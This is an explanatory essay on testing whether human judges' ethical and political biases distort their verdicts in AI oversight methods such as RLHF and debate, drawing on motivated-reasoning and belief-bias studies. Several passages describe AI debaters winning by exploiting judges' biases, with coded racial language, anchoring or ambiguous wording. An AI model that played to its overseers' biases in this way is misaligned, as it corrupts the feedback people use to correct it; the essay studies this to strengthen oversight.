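# Testing whether human judges' ethical biases distort their verdicts when the right answer is disputed

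## Why the experiment needs questions with known answers

Human oversight of AI means having people assess what AI systems produce and using those assessments to train or correct the systems. A judge is the person who decides which of two answers is better, or which of two arguing AI systems is right. Judges hold moral and political views and feel more loyal to some groups than to others, and these leanings can affect their verdicts on questions where they are irrelevant. To find out how often this happens, researchers need questions whose correct answers they already know; otherwise they cannot tell a distorted verdict from a sound one. But the subjects that stir these leanings tend to be ones on which informed people disagree. Geoffrey Irving and Amanda Askell, both then at OpenAI, pointed out this conflict in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019), which asked social scientists to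 help find out whether people are good enough judges to oversee advanced AI.

### How verdicts become training signals

Developers ask people to judge because nobody has managed to write rules that capture what people want from an AI system. In a 2018 talk in London, Askell gave the example of the seemingly clear rule "do not harm someone needlessly". Knocking a person over while shaking hands breaks the rule, but knocking them out of the path of a car does not. People see the difference at once, but a programmer would have to spell it out in advance for every situation. Developers therefore collect verdicts on particular cases and use a learning algorithm to find the pattern.

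The dominant method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which Coyne (2026) divides into four steps in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*. First, people rank several of a language model's outputs by some criterion, such as harmfulness. Second, where several people have ranked the same outputs, developers combine the rankings, for instance by majority. Third, they use the result to build a reward model, a second system that scores any possible output by how well it meets the criterion. Fourth, they adjust the language model to make high-scoring outputs more likely. An error in judging can therefore affect far more than the output being judged. If judges generally prefer answers that favor their political views, the reward model will score such answers highly, and the language model will learn to give them on questions that no judge ever saw.

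Whether this counts as an error depends on the judges' role. Coyne distinguishes judges who supply evidence, such as evidence about whether a statement is true, from judges who have authority to decide how a system should behave because they represent the public. A representative panel can settle a dispute without claiming to have found the correct answer. Only judges who supply evidence can get the answer wrong, and these experiments concern judges in that role.

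As AI systems take on harder tasks, judges lose the ability to check the results. *Cognitive Science*, the part of the UK AI Security Institute's research agenda on human supervision, gives the example of a judge who cannot tell how a program will run by reading it. Scalable oversight means supervising AI on tasks that people cannot check unaided. Most methods for doing this try to reduce a hard judgement to easier ones that people can make reliably.

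### Debate and consultancy

One of these methods is debate, which Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed in *AI safety via debate* (2018). Two AI systems receive the same question and each states an answer. They take turns making short statements up to a limit, and a human judge decides which gave the most true and useful information. One side's win is the other's loss, so developers can train the debaters by having them play against each other, much as they train systems to play Go.

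Suppose a judge asks two debaters where to go on holiday. One answers Alaska and the other Bali. The judge leans towards Bali because it is warmer, until the first debater points out that the judge's passport will not arrive in time. The second replies that the expedited passport service takes only two weeks. If the first debater has no answer to that, Bali wins. The judge knew nothing about passport services beforehand and had to follow only one line of argument. If both debaters are strong, the fact that neither found a better line is evidence that Bali is the right choice.

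Debate works only if "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". "AI safety via debate" treats this as a question for experiment, though it also offers an analogy from complexity theory, the study of how hard problems are for computers. The analogy treats the judge as a fast, fixed procedure H that accepts or rejects an argument. With one adviser, the judge can settle a question q if there is some argument x that H accepts, written ∃x H(q, x). With an opponent present, H must accept x whatever reply y the opponent gives, written ∃x ∀y H(q, x, y). Each further statement adds another "there is" (∃) or "for all" (∀). Given enough rounds and perfect debaters, a fast judge can settle every problem in PSPACE, a class that includes problems computer scientists believe to be far beyond what the judge could solve or check alone.

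The proof, however, lets the theorist choose a suitable H for each problem, while human judges can't be tailored that way. A bias is a flaw in H. If a judge rejects a sound step because of what it implies about some group, nothing in the proof corrects the error. Irving and colleagues asked whether any argument could change a judge's mind about a false statement the judge already believed. They also acknowledged that a reader might trust debate to tell a cat from a dog but still doubt it on complex moral questions.

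Researchers measure what the opponent contributes by comparing debate with consultancy, in which the judge hears a single adviser. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) gave their consultant a 50% chance of having to argue for the wrong answer. They meant this as a worst case of RLHF, where a person also faces one system that knows more and may mislead. The questions were about science fiction stories that the advisers had read and the judges had not. When the advisers were people, judges chose correctly 84% of the time after debate and 74% after consultancy, but the researchers found no difference between the two methods when the adviser was GPT-4.

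### What debate might do to a biased judge

Irving and Askell thought that debate could either reduce or increase the effect of a judge's bias on the verdict. If the judge is willing to drop the bias once somebody points it out, the honest debater gains by doing so, and the verdict may be fairer than the one the judge would have reached alone. But if the judge is happy to hear the bias confirmed, the debater who plays to it wins, and training reinforces that tactic, so later debaters use it more skilfully. As an example of how AI systems might exploit people's biases, Irving and Askell mention policy arguments put in coded racial language because it makes them more convincing.

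This suggested to them that debate would improve the verdicts of judges above some threshold of ability and make those of weaker judges worse. Askell had already described a "positive amplification threshold" in her talk, where she called it speculative and made it depend on goodness as well as rationality. The 2019 paper also calls the threshold "only intuition", reports no experiment that tests it, and names two ways the idea could fail. The range of ability between clear success and clear failure might be very wide, or the threshold might vary so much between questions that even strong judges fall short on many of them. The second possibility is more troubling for the study of ethical bias. A person might judge arguments about tax law well and arguments about abortion badly, in which case a good score on tax law would be weak evidence of how well they judge arguments about abortion.

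### Nine requirements that conflict

Testing any of this runs into a puzzle before bias even comes into it. Developers want debate for problems where no other source of truth exists; where one does exist, they can train the AI system on it directly. Yet without another source of truth, nobody can check whether a debate led to the right answer. The term for a large class of such problems in *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) is "fuzzy tasks", which lack clear criteria of success and on which human judgement is systematically flawed. Irving and Askell proposed to begin with simple questions whose answers the experimenters know and the judge does not, and to work up to complex, value-laden ones. Any conclusion about the problems for which people actually want debate is then an inference from problems where they could do without it. (For questions that hinge on lasting disagreement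 between people, the two authors were willing to let the AI system hold off acting.)

They set out nine requirements for the task, meaning the questions together with whatever information the debaters and the judge receive:

1. The experimenters know the true answer from some source other than the debate.
2. A false answer is plausible, and the judge does not know the true one at the start.
3. The debaters know more than the judge.
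4. A complete proof of the answer would not fit into the debate; otherwise one side could simply write it out, and the opponent would not matter.
5. The judge can check some facts. Nobody can usefully debate a coin toss that only the debaters saw.
6. Nothing in the debaters' manner, such as tone of voice or a long pause, gives the liar away.
7. Enough questions, judges and debaters are available for a statistically sound result.
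8. The task touches a known bias, for example a racial or gender bias (optional).
9. The task resembles the real questions that people will put to AI, in science, mathematics or ethics (ideally).

Askell ranked these wishes similarly in her talk, listing a verifiable answer among the essentials and the presence of bias among the things that would be nice to have. That order makes sense for a first test of debate in general, but a study of ethical bias has nothing to study without the bias, so it needs both known answers and a known bias.

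Criminal sentencing shows why that is hard. The date a sentencing law took effect is on record, and few people would reject it because of their politics. Whether longer sentences reduce reoffending is more politically charged, but experimenters must rely on research that may be incomplete or divided. Whether the sentences are just may stir the strongest feelings, and no record or study settles it. Experimenters therefore have less to check a verdict against as the question comes closer to the judge's values. Making the questions realistic adds to the difficulty, because the paper expects advanced AI to work on matters such as hiring, medicine and public policy, which mix facts and values. Irving and Askell warned that experiments on ethical biases "may make it more difficult to find tasks with reliable ground truth", especially on subjects that divide people. They suggested running many different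 experiments, each covering part of the uncertainty, but conceded that this would take longer and might miss how the requirements interact.

Irving and Askell's sample tasks show a trade-off between certainty about the answer and relevance to bias. In one, two debaters see a picture of a cat or a dog and argue about it before a judge who may see only one pixel from each of them. The answer is certain, but Irving and Askell acknowledge that the task is quite unrealistic and has no obvious relation to biases. In another, two experts debate a question from their field before a layperson. The experimenters could choose a field that overlaps with race or gender, but the answer is whatever the experts agree on, which Irving and Askell call "only approximate truth". They also considered debates over job applications, where the experimenters know only that the applicant's name should make no difference.

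The ground truth is the correct answer to a question, established independently of the judges under test. The answer key is the experimenters' record of the ground truth, and it can be wrong. Michael and colleagues took their key from a set of reading questions that every annotator with unlimited time had answered correctly, while most annotators with 45 seconds had not. Such agreement is strong evidence for a question about the plot of a story. On a charged subject, the people who compile the key may share a leaning, and a judge who is right where they are wrong will then look biased. Irving and Askell hold that a right answer can exist even where people fail to give it, namely the one they would reach with unlimited knowledge and reflection and without their biases, but experimenters have no way to obtain that answer for a key.

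### Why cognitive biases are easier to test

An ethical bias is a moral, political or group-based leaning that sways a verdict for reasons irrelevant to the question. Irving and Askell give examples, such as favouring one's own group, rather than a definition. A cognitive bias is a habit of thought that causes errors whatever a person's values. A standard example is anchoring, in which the first piece of information a person receives pulls their judgment towards it. Anchoring can affect a guess about the length of a river as easily as a guess about the cost of immigration, so experimenters can study it using subjects that nobody feels strongly about.

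*AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026) used detective stories with known culprits. In the experiment, 369 people judged debates in which one AI debater accused the culprit and the other accused an innocent suspect. In most of the debates, one side's arguments exploited anchoring or another weakness of judgement, such as a liking for jargon. This moved verdicts towards that side by an average of 8.6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). The researchers kept only manipulations that had already swayed at least one of six AI models, so the figure applies to arguments selected for their persuasiveness. The result is a reason to worry about debate, but it provides little evidence about ethical bias, because few readers have a political stake in who committed a fictional crime.

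The stories that Michael and colleagues used have the same limitation. Before the arguments began, judges in 91% of the debates put the probability of either answer between 45% and 55%. The researchers wanted judges who could not guess the answer, but this also meant that the judges had no convictions that might have led them to resist the evidence.

Confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes, is harder to classify. It is a cognitive bias, but when the belief is political, it has the same effect as an ethical bias. According to *Confirmation bias* (2025), researchers have rarely studied it in scalable oversight, although they have studied it widely in other interactions between people and computers.

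### What has changed since 2019

When Irving and Askell wrote, AI systems could not hold a debate in ordinary language, so they proposed using human debaters. They recognised that experts may be poor liars, and that if only the dishonest side argues badly, honesty will appear to win where a more practised liar would have beaten it. Researchers no longer need human debaters. Besides the detective stories of Liu and colleagues, *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) reports debates in which two AI systems argued over disputed factual claims about COVID-19 before people with opposed prior beliefs. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) also examines prior beliefs, in both human and AI judges. AI debaters make arguments easy to produce and defend falsehoods on request without apparent qualms, but they do not make correct answers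 any easier to obtain.

AISI still lists systematic human error as an open problem. In its agenda, it says judges may introduce such error into training because of idiosyncratic prior beliefs, limited attention, cognitive biases, flawed reasoning and "moral blind spots". Random errors tend to cancel out when developers combine judges' verdicts, but a blind spot that most judges share does not. This matters for the remedies that AISI wants researchers to try, several of which grew out of Irving and Askell's paper: giving more weight to confident judges, pooling verdicts, letting judges confer, and allowing them more time. Judges who share a bias can be confident and unanimous and still be wrong. AISI also calls for trials of oversight methods with human participants, starting with small ones that improve the experimental design. It cites earlier studies at OpenAI in which dishonest debaters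 could win through ambiguous wording or through arguments whose flaws were hard to find.

In its work on human error, AISI assumes that AI outputs have an "in-theory knowable ground truth quality", even if nobody can discern it right away. A program that crashes fits this assumption easily. An answer about the just length of a prison sentence fits it only if such questions have right answers that somebody could come to know. A paper on AISI's website lists "plural and contested values" as a bottleneck in human supervision separate from biased judgement. The separation is sound, because a biased judge has made a mistake, while a judge with unusual values may not have. Since both can return the same verdict, researchers can tell the mistake from the disagreement only if they have established the right answer independently of the verdicts.

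## Deciding what counts as interference

Interference occurs when an ethical bias makes judges less accurate or shifts their verdicts. Suppose two judges read the same debate about whether longer prison sentences reduce reoffending, and they pick opposing debaters. One of the verdicts must be wrong, but the disagreement does not show that an ethical bias misled either judge, because judges can disagree for other reasons.

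### Four sources of disagreement

One judge may have information that the other lacks, such as a study of reoffending that neither debater mentioned. The judges may have different prior beliefs about how probable the claim was. They may have different values, with one caring most about protecting the public and the other about giving prisoners a second chance. Or one of them may handle the evidence in a biased way, accepting a weak study whose result they like but hunting for flaws in an equally weak study whose result they dislike.

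Only biased handling of the evidence is clearly interference. Russo (2018), in *Bayesian Revision vs. Information Distortion*, describes how people skew their evaluation of each new piece of evidence towards the option they already prefer, even when politics isn't involved. When the preference comes from a moral or political leaning, the distortion is an ethical bias.

Differences in information are easy to mistake for bias. Ditto (2019) points out in *Partisan Bias and Its Discontents* that two groups could process everything they read without bias and still end up with different beliefs because they read different things. One group could even be more accurate just because its newspapers were more accurate. A survey showing that one side knows fewer facts is therefore weak evidence of how well its members reason. Debate experiments avoid part of this problem because every judge can read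 the same transcript, but judges still bring their prior knowledge.

### When values may decide a verdict

Judges may legitimately apply different values when their task is to make a value judgment. Two judges asked whether ten years in prison is a just sentence for burglary may disagree without either making a factual mistake, because one gives more weight to what the burglar deserves and the other to what prison does to people. Whether ten-year sentences reduce reoffending, however, is a factual question. A judge's wish to see burglars suffer is not evidence of what they do after release, so it interferes if it affects the verdict.

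Many real questions combine facts and values. Judges could agree on how far longer prison sentences reduce reoffending and still disagree on whether a government should introduce them. An experimenter who marked one of those answers wrong would be recording a disagreement about values as an error. It is safer to split the question and score only the factual part.

Values can also affect a factual verdict by making one kind of mistake seem worse than another. A judge who thinks it much worse to condemn a harmless policy than to excuse a harmful one will want more evidence before condemning it. That caution is sensible if somebody will act on the verdict, but judges may also apply it when they only have to say which answer is more probable, where it is out of place. Experimenters can discourage this by asking for a probability, or by paying the same amount for every correct verdict.

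### How sound reasoning produces opposite verdicts

Prior beliefs cause more trouble, because judges are supposed to use them. Bayes' rule, the standard account of how evidence should change a belief, is easiest to apply with odds. A probability of 0.8 means odds of 4 to 1, since the claim is four times as likely to be true as false. The rule is:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The posterior odds are the odds that a claim is true given the evidence. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if the claim is true, divided by its probability if the claim is false.

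Suppose one judge initially gives the claim about sentencing a probability of 0.8 and another gives it 0.2. Both read evidence that is three times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false. The first judge's odds rise from 4:1 to 12:1, a probability of about 0.92. The second judge's rise from 1:4 to 3:4, a probability of about 0.43. Each picks the answer that now seems more probable, so they return opposite verdicts. Yet both gave the evidence the same weight and moved towards the claim, and neither reasoned badly.

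After a second, independent piece of evidence of the same strength, the two judges' probabilities would be 0.97 and 0.69, and both would accept the claim. A judge who treats unwelcome evidence as worthless, giving it a likelihood ratio of 1, stays at 0.2 however much of it the honest debater supplies. After one piece of evidence, this stubborn judge and the merely doubtful one give the same wrong verdict, and an AI system trained on their verdicts would learn the same wrong lesson from each, but a longer debate can help only the doubtful judge.

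Experimenters can look for the difference by asking judges for a probability before and after the debate, then dividing the posterior odds by the prior odds. Both judges in the example score 3. If the second had finished at 0.27 instead of 0.43, the score would have been 1.5, which would suggest that this judge gave the evidence less weight.

Even unequal weights do not prove bias, because a prior belief can reasonably affect how far a person trusts a source. The blog essay *Confirmation Bias As Misfire Of Normal Bayesian Reasoning* (Slate Star Codex, 2020) gives the example of a friend near Berkeley who reports a coyote outside her house. The listener believes her because coyotes live in the hills there. If the same friend reports a polar bear, the listener concludes that she is mistaken, lying or hallucinating. It would be foolish to trust both reports equally, even though they come from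 the same person.

The effect can be large. Suppose the two judges think a witness is equally likely to always tell the truth or to answer at random, and the witness affirms the claim about sentencing. By Bayes' rule, the judge who began at 0.8 should now put the chance that the witness is truthful at 0.62, and the judge who began at 0.2 should put it at 0.29. An observer who knew only those two ratings might well call one judge gullible and the other closed-minded. A judge who began at 0.5 should still put the chance that the witness is truthful at 0.5.

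This defence must have a limit because, as Ditto observes, people who judged evidence solely by its fit with their beliefs could never discover that they were wrong. The line between reasonable doubt and bias is still disputed. The philosopher Neil Levy and the psychologist Keith Stanovich argued over it in the Social Epistemology Review and Reply Collective after Stanovich published a book on myside bias, the tendency to evaluate evidence in favour of one's own prior beliefs. Levy's review questioned whether that tendency is irrational.

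### Measuring accuracy and lean

When the experimenters have an answer key, they can start with a simple comparison. They divide the judges into camps, groups that share a leaning on the subject, and measure that leaning before the experiment. An item is congruent for a camp if its correct answer suits the camp, and incongruent if it does not. Then:

congruence gap = accuracy on congruent items − accuracy on incongruent items

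A camp may score higher on congruent items, those that suit its leaning, only because they are easier. Suppose camp A scores 80% on its congruent items and 60% on the rest, a gap of 20 points. If the first set is simply easier, camp B will also score 80% on those items and 60% on the rest. But the easier items are incongruent for camp B, so its gap will be −20, and the two gaps will average zero. If the judges' leanings cause the gap, both camps will have positive gaps. Experimenters therefore need judges from both camps and items that suit each camp.

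The congruence gap does not show whether judges have trouble telling true claims from false ones or are simply too ready to give the answer they like. Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study decisions under uncertainty, measures these separately. The hit rate H is the share of true claims that judges call true. The false alarm rate F is the share of false claims that they call true. The two measures are:

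d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

Here z converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve, so z(0.50) is 0 and z(0.84) is about 1. A larger d′ means judges are better at telling true from false. A negative c means they lean towards answering "true", and a positive c means they lean towards "false".

The invented figures below are for verdicts on 100 true and 100 false claims, each of which would please camp A if true and camp B if false.

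| Judges | Hits | False alarms | Accuracy | Congruence gap | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camp A | 84 | 50 | 67% | 34 points | 0.99 | −0.50 |
| Camp B | 50 | 16 | 67% | 34 points | 0.99 | +0.50 |
| Judges with no lean | 69 | 31 | 69% | 0 | 0.99 | 0 |
| Inattentive judges with no lean | 60 | 40 | 60% | 0 | 0.51 | 0 |

Camps A and B distinguish true from false as well as the judges with no lean do, and their overall accuracy is only two points lower. But most of their errors are on items whose correct answer is unwelcome to them. Camp A accepts too many false claims, and camp B rejects too many true ones. The inattentive judges make more mistakes but favour neither side. An experimenter who reported only overall accuracy would worry more about the inattentive judges, although their errors do less to push an AI system's politics one way.

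A lean is not necessarily a fault. A judge who wants to keep the expected cost of mistakes low should call a claim true when

likelihood ratio > [(1 − p) / p] × [cost of a false alarm / cost of a miss]

where p is the prior probability that the claim is true and a miss is a true claim called false. If both mistakes cost the same, only the prior matters. In the usual model, where the strength of evidence for true and for false claims follows two bell curves of equal width, the best value of c is then the natural logarithm of (1 − p)/p, divided by d′. Camp A's lean of −0.50 is what this formula gives for a careful judge with a prior of about 0.62, and camp B's is right for a prior of about 0.38. Nothing in the table can show whether these judges distorted the evidence or just disagreed mildly before they saw it.

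A stronger prior would make the judge look more biased. With the same d′, an ideal judge whose prior is 0.8 would accept 97% of the true claims and 82% of the false ones. On the balanced set in the table, that judge would be right only 58% of the time. If 80% of the claims were true, as the judge expected, the judge would be right 81% of the time, while a judge with no lean would still be right 69% of the time. How biased a rational judge looks therefore depends partly on the experimenter's mix of items.

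An unbalanced mix can also make one camp look worse than the other. An article on misperceptions among American conservatives, which Brewminate republished, suggests that conservatives might hold more false beliefs even if both sides were equally biased, because the falsehoods that get the most attention may tend to favour conservatives. In the table, both camps are equally biased: each accepts half of the false claims that please it and 16% of those that please its opponents. If 80 of every 100 false claims in circulation pleased camp A and the other 20 pleased camp B, A's members would believe about 43 of the 100 and B's members about 23.

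### Partisan bias or prior belief?

Psychologists studying American politics have argued over these alternatives for years. Many of them are looking for politically motivated reasoning, in which people process information to reach a conclusion that suits their political group. The Cultural Cognition Project, a research group that studies how values shape beliefs about public risks, doubts that many people define themselves by ideology. It treats political outlook as a convenient proxy for the groups people feel they belong to.

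The largest body of evidence comes from studies with a matched-information design, in which experimenters give everyone almost identical material and change only whether it suits the reader's politics. In the classic example, from 1979, supporters and opponents of capital punishment rated the methods of invented studies on whether executions deter murder. The experimenters varied the results but kept the methods the same, and both groups rated the methods higher when they liked the results.

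*At Least Bias Is Bipartisan* (Ditto, Liu and colleagues, 2018) combined 51 such studies, with 18,815 participants in all. People tended to judge material more favourably when it suited their politics, with an average correlation of r = 0.245 (95% confidence interval 0.208 to 0.280). This is a modest effect, equivalent to about 6% of the variation in judgements. It was nearly the same for liberals (0.235) as for conservatives (0.255), and was no weaker when the material was scientific.

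Ditto and colleagues estimated that the true effect in a given study could lie anywhere from almost zero to about 0.49, and none of the study features they examined explained the variation. The nine unpublished studies found roughly half the effect of the published ones (0.139 against 0.266), so the published studies may overstate it. More important for the design of debate experiments, these studies generally measured how highly people rated a study, a policy or a politician's conduct, not how often they gave a wrong answer. Approval of a policy is partly a value judgment, so some political influence on it is legitimate.

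Baron and Jost (2019), in *False Equivalence*, rejected the conclusion that liberals and conservatives are equally biased. They argued that the original researchers had chosen topics and materials for other purposes and in ways that tended to hide differences between left and right. They also doubted that the studies measured bias, since it is "perfectly rational to evaluate new information on the basis of prior beliefs". On that view, someone with good reason to think that executions do not deter murder should be suspicious of a study that finds they do. Finally, they complained that social psychologists are under pressure to portray liberals and conservatives as equivalent.

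In reply, Ditto argued that most of the researchers had not been comparing left with right, so they had little motive to steer the result. Ditto also noted that the topics included many of the most contentious in American politics. On the objection about priors, Ditto argued that prior beliefs should affect what a person believes after reading a study, but that Bayes' rule doesn't justify using them to judge the study's quality. The meta-analysis had therefore left out experiments that measured only people's general attitudes after reading the material. Ditto also asked 401 Americans about results of this type, and more than 90% called them biased.

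That survey shows what people mean by bias, but it doesn't establish what is rational. The argument from Bayes' rule is stronger, though it works better for some ratings than for others. A reader can check in the paper whether a study had a control group, so the study's result should not affect that rating. But how much to trust the study as a whole also depends on flaws the reader can't see, and a surprising result is some evidence of such flaws, just as the friend's report of a polar bear is evidence of a mistake. Experimenters can reduce this ambiguity by asking judges to rate specific steps of an argument instead of its overall quality.

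Ditto names three findings that are hard to justify as Bayesian reasoning. People judged the same mark on a ballot paper valid if it favoured their candidate and invalid if it did not. They thought the same dirty campaign trick was worse when the other party used it. They were also more likely to see intimidation in a video of a protest when they opposed its cause. The ballot example is the clearest, because expecting one's candidate to win gives no information about whether a particular mark is legible. But in the meta-analysis by Ditto and colleagues, the ballot study had an effect of only 0.041, which is not statistically significant. With 100 participants, the study could have missed an effect of average size, so it is not strong evidence against partisan bias either. The effects for the campaign trick and the protest were larger, at 0.194 and 0.366.

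Tappin, Pennycook and Rand's *Thinking clearly about causal inferences of politically motivated reasoning* turned the point about priors into a general criticism of the standard designs. Experimenters can randomly assign participants to read different versions of a study, but they cannot randomly assign them to be Democrats or Republicans. Members of the two parties differ both in what they want to be true and in what they already think is true. When they react differently to the same study, experimenters cannot tell which of these differences is responsible.

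Ditto and colleagues had conceded much of this. They described a "catch-22" in all research on motivated reasoning. To make a conclusion more or less welcome, experimenters have to change some information, and the changed information might itself justify a different judgement. Experimenters can limit the problem by using material whose correct reading people can calculate, as Kahan and colleagues did in their experiment on motivated numeracy. Another way is to design the experiment so that each person's prior belief gives no reason to favour either conclusion.

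### A test in which there is nothing to learn

*The Fake News Effect* (Thaler, 2020) takes the second approach. Participants first give their median guess for the answer to a factual question, which is the number they think is equally likely to be too high or too low. One question states that the American murder and manslaughter rate was 54 per million people in 2008, before Barack Obama became president, and asks for the rate in 2016. A message then tells participants that the answer is either greater or less than their guess.

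The computer randomly picks one of two sources for the message. "True News" always tells the truth and "Fake News" never does, and participants do not know which one they have. They rate the chance that the message came from True News on an eleven-point scale from 0/10 to 10/10. Thaler set the payments so that participants would have the best chance of a $10 bonus if they guessed and rated honestly.

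If the guess really is a person's median, each message is as likely to come from one source as from the other. Let p be the chance of True News before the message arrives. A participant who reads "greater than" and follows Bayes' rule will calculate:

P(True News | message) = (p × ½) / [p × ½ + (1 − p) × ½] = p

The calculation is the same for "less than." A Republican and a Democrat may have made very different guesses about the murder rate, but because the message refers to each person's own guess, neither has reason to find one message more credible than the other. The test also doesn't count some ordinary errors of reasoning as interference. People who cling too tightly to their first beliefs, or who generally give new evidence too little weight, should still trust both messages equally.

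Thaler's model of motivated reasoning adds one term:

log-odds of trust = log-odds of p + φ × [m(true) − m(fake)]

Here m is how much a person would like it if the message were true or if it were fake, and φ (phi) is how much those preferences affect the person's reasoning. Someone with φ = 0 follows Bayes' rule. If φ is above zero, a Republican who would like the murder rate to have risen under Obama will trust a "greater than" message more than a "less than" message. The experiment cannot separate φ from m, so a strong wish with a slight effect on reasoning looks the same as a mild wish with a large effect.

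Thaler ran the experiment online in June 2018. Of the 987 Americans who passed the attention checks, 627 preferred the Democrats and 270 preferred the Republicans. Thaler excluded the other 90, who rated the parties equally, from the main analysis. Nine of the topics were political, including refugees and crime, gun laws, racial discrimination in hiring, and climate change. On these topics, participants rated a message that suited their party 9.1 percentage points more likely to be True News than one that did not (standard error 0.6). The gap was statistically significant on eight of the nine topics and wider among stronger partisans. People trusted welcome political messages more, and unwelcome ones less, than messages on neutral matters such as the latitude of the centre of the United States. A preregistered replication a year later confirmed the main findings.

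The design can detect motivated reasoning by testing whether trust in a message depends on its direction, so nobody has to know whether a participant's guess or rating was right. Thaler did need the true answers to send the messages and pay the bonuses, but an error in one of them would only mislabel some true messages as fake and some fake ones as true. The gap in trust between welcome and unwelcome messages would remain. The method is therefore unusually robust for subjects on which experimenters cannot fully trust their own answer key.

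Two further results bear on the worry that priors and motives are hard to separate. Participants trusted Fake News about 6 points more than True News on political topics, but not on neutral ones. A false message always places the truth further in the direction of a person's existing error, so Thaler interprets this result as a sign that the errors came partly from earlier motivated reasoning. If so, explaining a verdict by the judge's prior does not always rule out ethical bias, because that bias may have helped to form the prior. Half of the participants also made a second guess after reading the message, and they were more likely to follow messages that suited their party, although none of the messages gave them a reason to change their minds.

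The interpretation depends heavily on people reporting their medians correctly. Suppose participants follow Bayes' rule and think the two sources equally likely, but give guesses that are slightly less partisan than their real beliefs. If they privately think there is a 54.5% chance that the truth lies on their party's side of the guess, they will rate welcome messages 54.5% likely to be true and unwelcome ones 45.5%. This small, consistent reporting error would produce a 9-point gap, which is the entire effect.

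Thaler tests several versions of this objection. If people had only been pulling their guesses towards what others think, they should have done the same on neutral questions, but they did not. If they had misreported on purpose to make the messages easier to rate, they should have guessed more honestly in the first round, before they knew that any messages would follow. But their guesses scored almost the same in that round as later (76.2 against 75.9 points). The results were also not limited to people who gave a lopsided range of likely answers, a sign that they might have confused the median with the mean.

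It is harder to exclude the possibility that reading any message makes people think again, and that thinking again brings them closer to their party's view. Thaler found that participants spent about as long on welcome messages as on unwelcome ones (14.6 and 14.8 seconds). But people could have second thoughts equally often after both, so the similar times are weak evidence against this explanation.

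The experiment also differs from a debate in that it works only for questions with numerical answers, and participants saw a bare statement with no argument to evaluate. The average ratings imply odds of about 1.6 to 1 that a welcome message was true and 1.1 to 1 that an unwelcome one was. Whether the message was welcome therefore had roughly the same effect as evidence with a likelihood ratio of 1.45, compared with 3 for a single piece of evidence in the earlier example. A motive of that average strength could decide a close debate, but it would rarely let a debater win against much better evidence unless the debater could strengthen the motive.

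## Questions whose answer is fixed by logic or by construction

Experimenters can be surest of the correct answer when it doesn't depend on the charged subject. They take a problem with one correct answer, such as a short argument to check or a sum to work out, and phrase it in terms of abortion or gun control. The subject may stir the judges' feelings, but the answer would be the same if the problem were about salads or skin cream. A wrong answer is therefore a mistake whatever the judge's values, and if judges' mistakes tend to favor their own politics, an ethical bias is a likely cause.

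### Valid and invalid arguments

An argument is valid if its conclusion must be true whenever its premises are true. The premises may be false. *(Ideo)Logical Reasoning* (Gampa, Wojcik and colleagues, 2019) gives this example: everything made of plants is healthy, cigarettes are made of plants, so cigarettes are healthy. The argument is valid, but many people reject it because the conclusion is absurd. They accept the same argument more readily when it is about salads. Psychologists call this belief bias. *Language models, like humans, show content effects on reasoning tasks* describes an earlier study in which people accepted invalid arguments 90% of the time if the conclusion was believable.

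Liberals and conservatives find different political conclusions believable, so belief bias should push them in opposite directions. One argument that Gampa and colleagues used goes like this:

- Any dangerous drug should be illegal.
- Marijuana is a dangerous drug.
- Therefore marijuana should be illegal.

The argument is valid. People who want marijuana to be legal can deny one of the premises, but they have to admit that the conclusion follows. Another argument concerns abortion:

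- If a living thing is not a person, people have a right to end its life.
- A fetus is a person.
- Therefore nobody has a right to end the life of a fetus.

This argument is invalid because its first premise covers only living things that are not persons, which leaves open whether people may ever end the life of a person. The same flaw is easier to see in an argument about an uncontroversial subject: if someone is not a doctor, she can catch a cold; Anna is a doctor; therefore Anna cannot catch a cold.

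Both conclusions suit conservatives. A conservative who judged the arguments by their conclusions alone would accept both and be wrong about the abortion argument, while a liberal who did the same would reject both and be wrong about the marijuana argument. The marijuana argument is therefore a congruent item for conservatives, and the abortion argument is a congruent item for liberals. With a matching pair of arguments for liberal conclusions, experimenters have enough items to distinguish a political lean from a general weakness in logic.

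Gampa and colleagues ran the test on three groups. The first were volunteers on YourMorals.org, a psychology research website, who each judged 16 political arguments. The second were visitors to Project Implicit, another research site, who practised on four easy arguments with feedback and then judged four political ones in more conversational language. The third was a nationally representative sample of American liberals and conservatives, without moderates, who judged the same four political arguments. In the table below, the odds ratio measures how far accuracy depended on whether the correct answer suited the participant's politics. A value of 1 would mean that this made no difference.

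| Sample | People | Correct answers | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| YourMorals.org | 924 | 73% | 2.20 |
| Project Implicit | 1,489 | 53% | 1.26 |
| Nationally representative | 1,109 | 56% | 1.17 |

The first result makes the political bias look larger than it is. When Gampa and colleagues analysed which arguments people accepted, instead of which they got right, each unit of conservatism raised the odds of accepting a conservative conclusion by 49% relative to a liberal one. This lean helps accuracy on valid arguments and hurts it on invalid ones, so an analysis of accuracy counts it twice, which gives a factor of about 2.2 (1.49 × 1.49). Most people followed the logic most of the time, though their politics also influenced their answers. Validity had a much larger effect than politics, multiplying the odds of acceptance by about 8.6, enough to turn a 50% chance into a 90% chance.

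The lean was also about the same for valid and invalid arguments. In signal detection terms, politics changed how readily people answered "valid" (c), but liking the conclusion did not affect how well they told valid from invalid arguments (d′).

The other two samples are harder to interpret because their members could barely do the task, on which guessing would have given 50%. The question they answered was also ambiguous. They rated whether claims were "logically sound", and in logic a sound argument must have true premises as well as being valid. A participant who knew this and rejected a premise would have been right to call a valid argument unsound. The ambiguity cannot explain the whole pattern, because the YourMorals volunteers showed the largest effect and had to say only whether the conclusion followed from the premises, but a new experiment should still avoid the word "sound".

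The study cannot show whether liberals or conservatives are more biased. In the national sample, conservatives' agreement with the two sets of conclusions differed by 1.48 points on the rating scale and liberals' by 0.39, so conservatives had more opportunity for bias. The two groups judged arguments without political content equally well.

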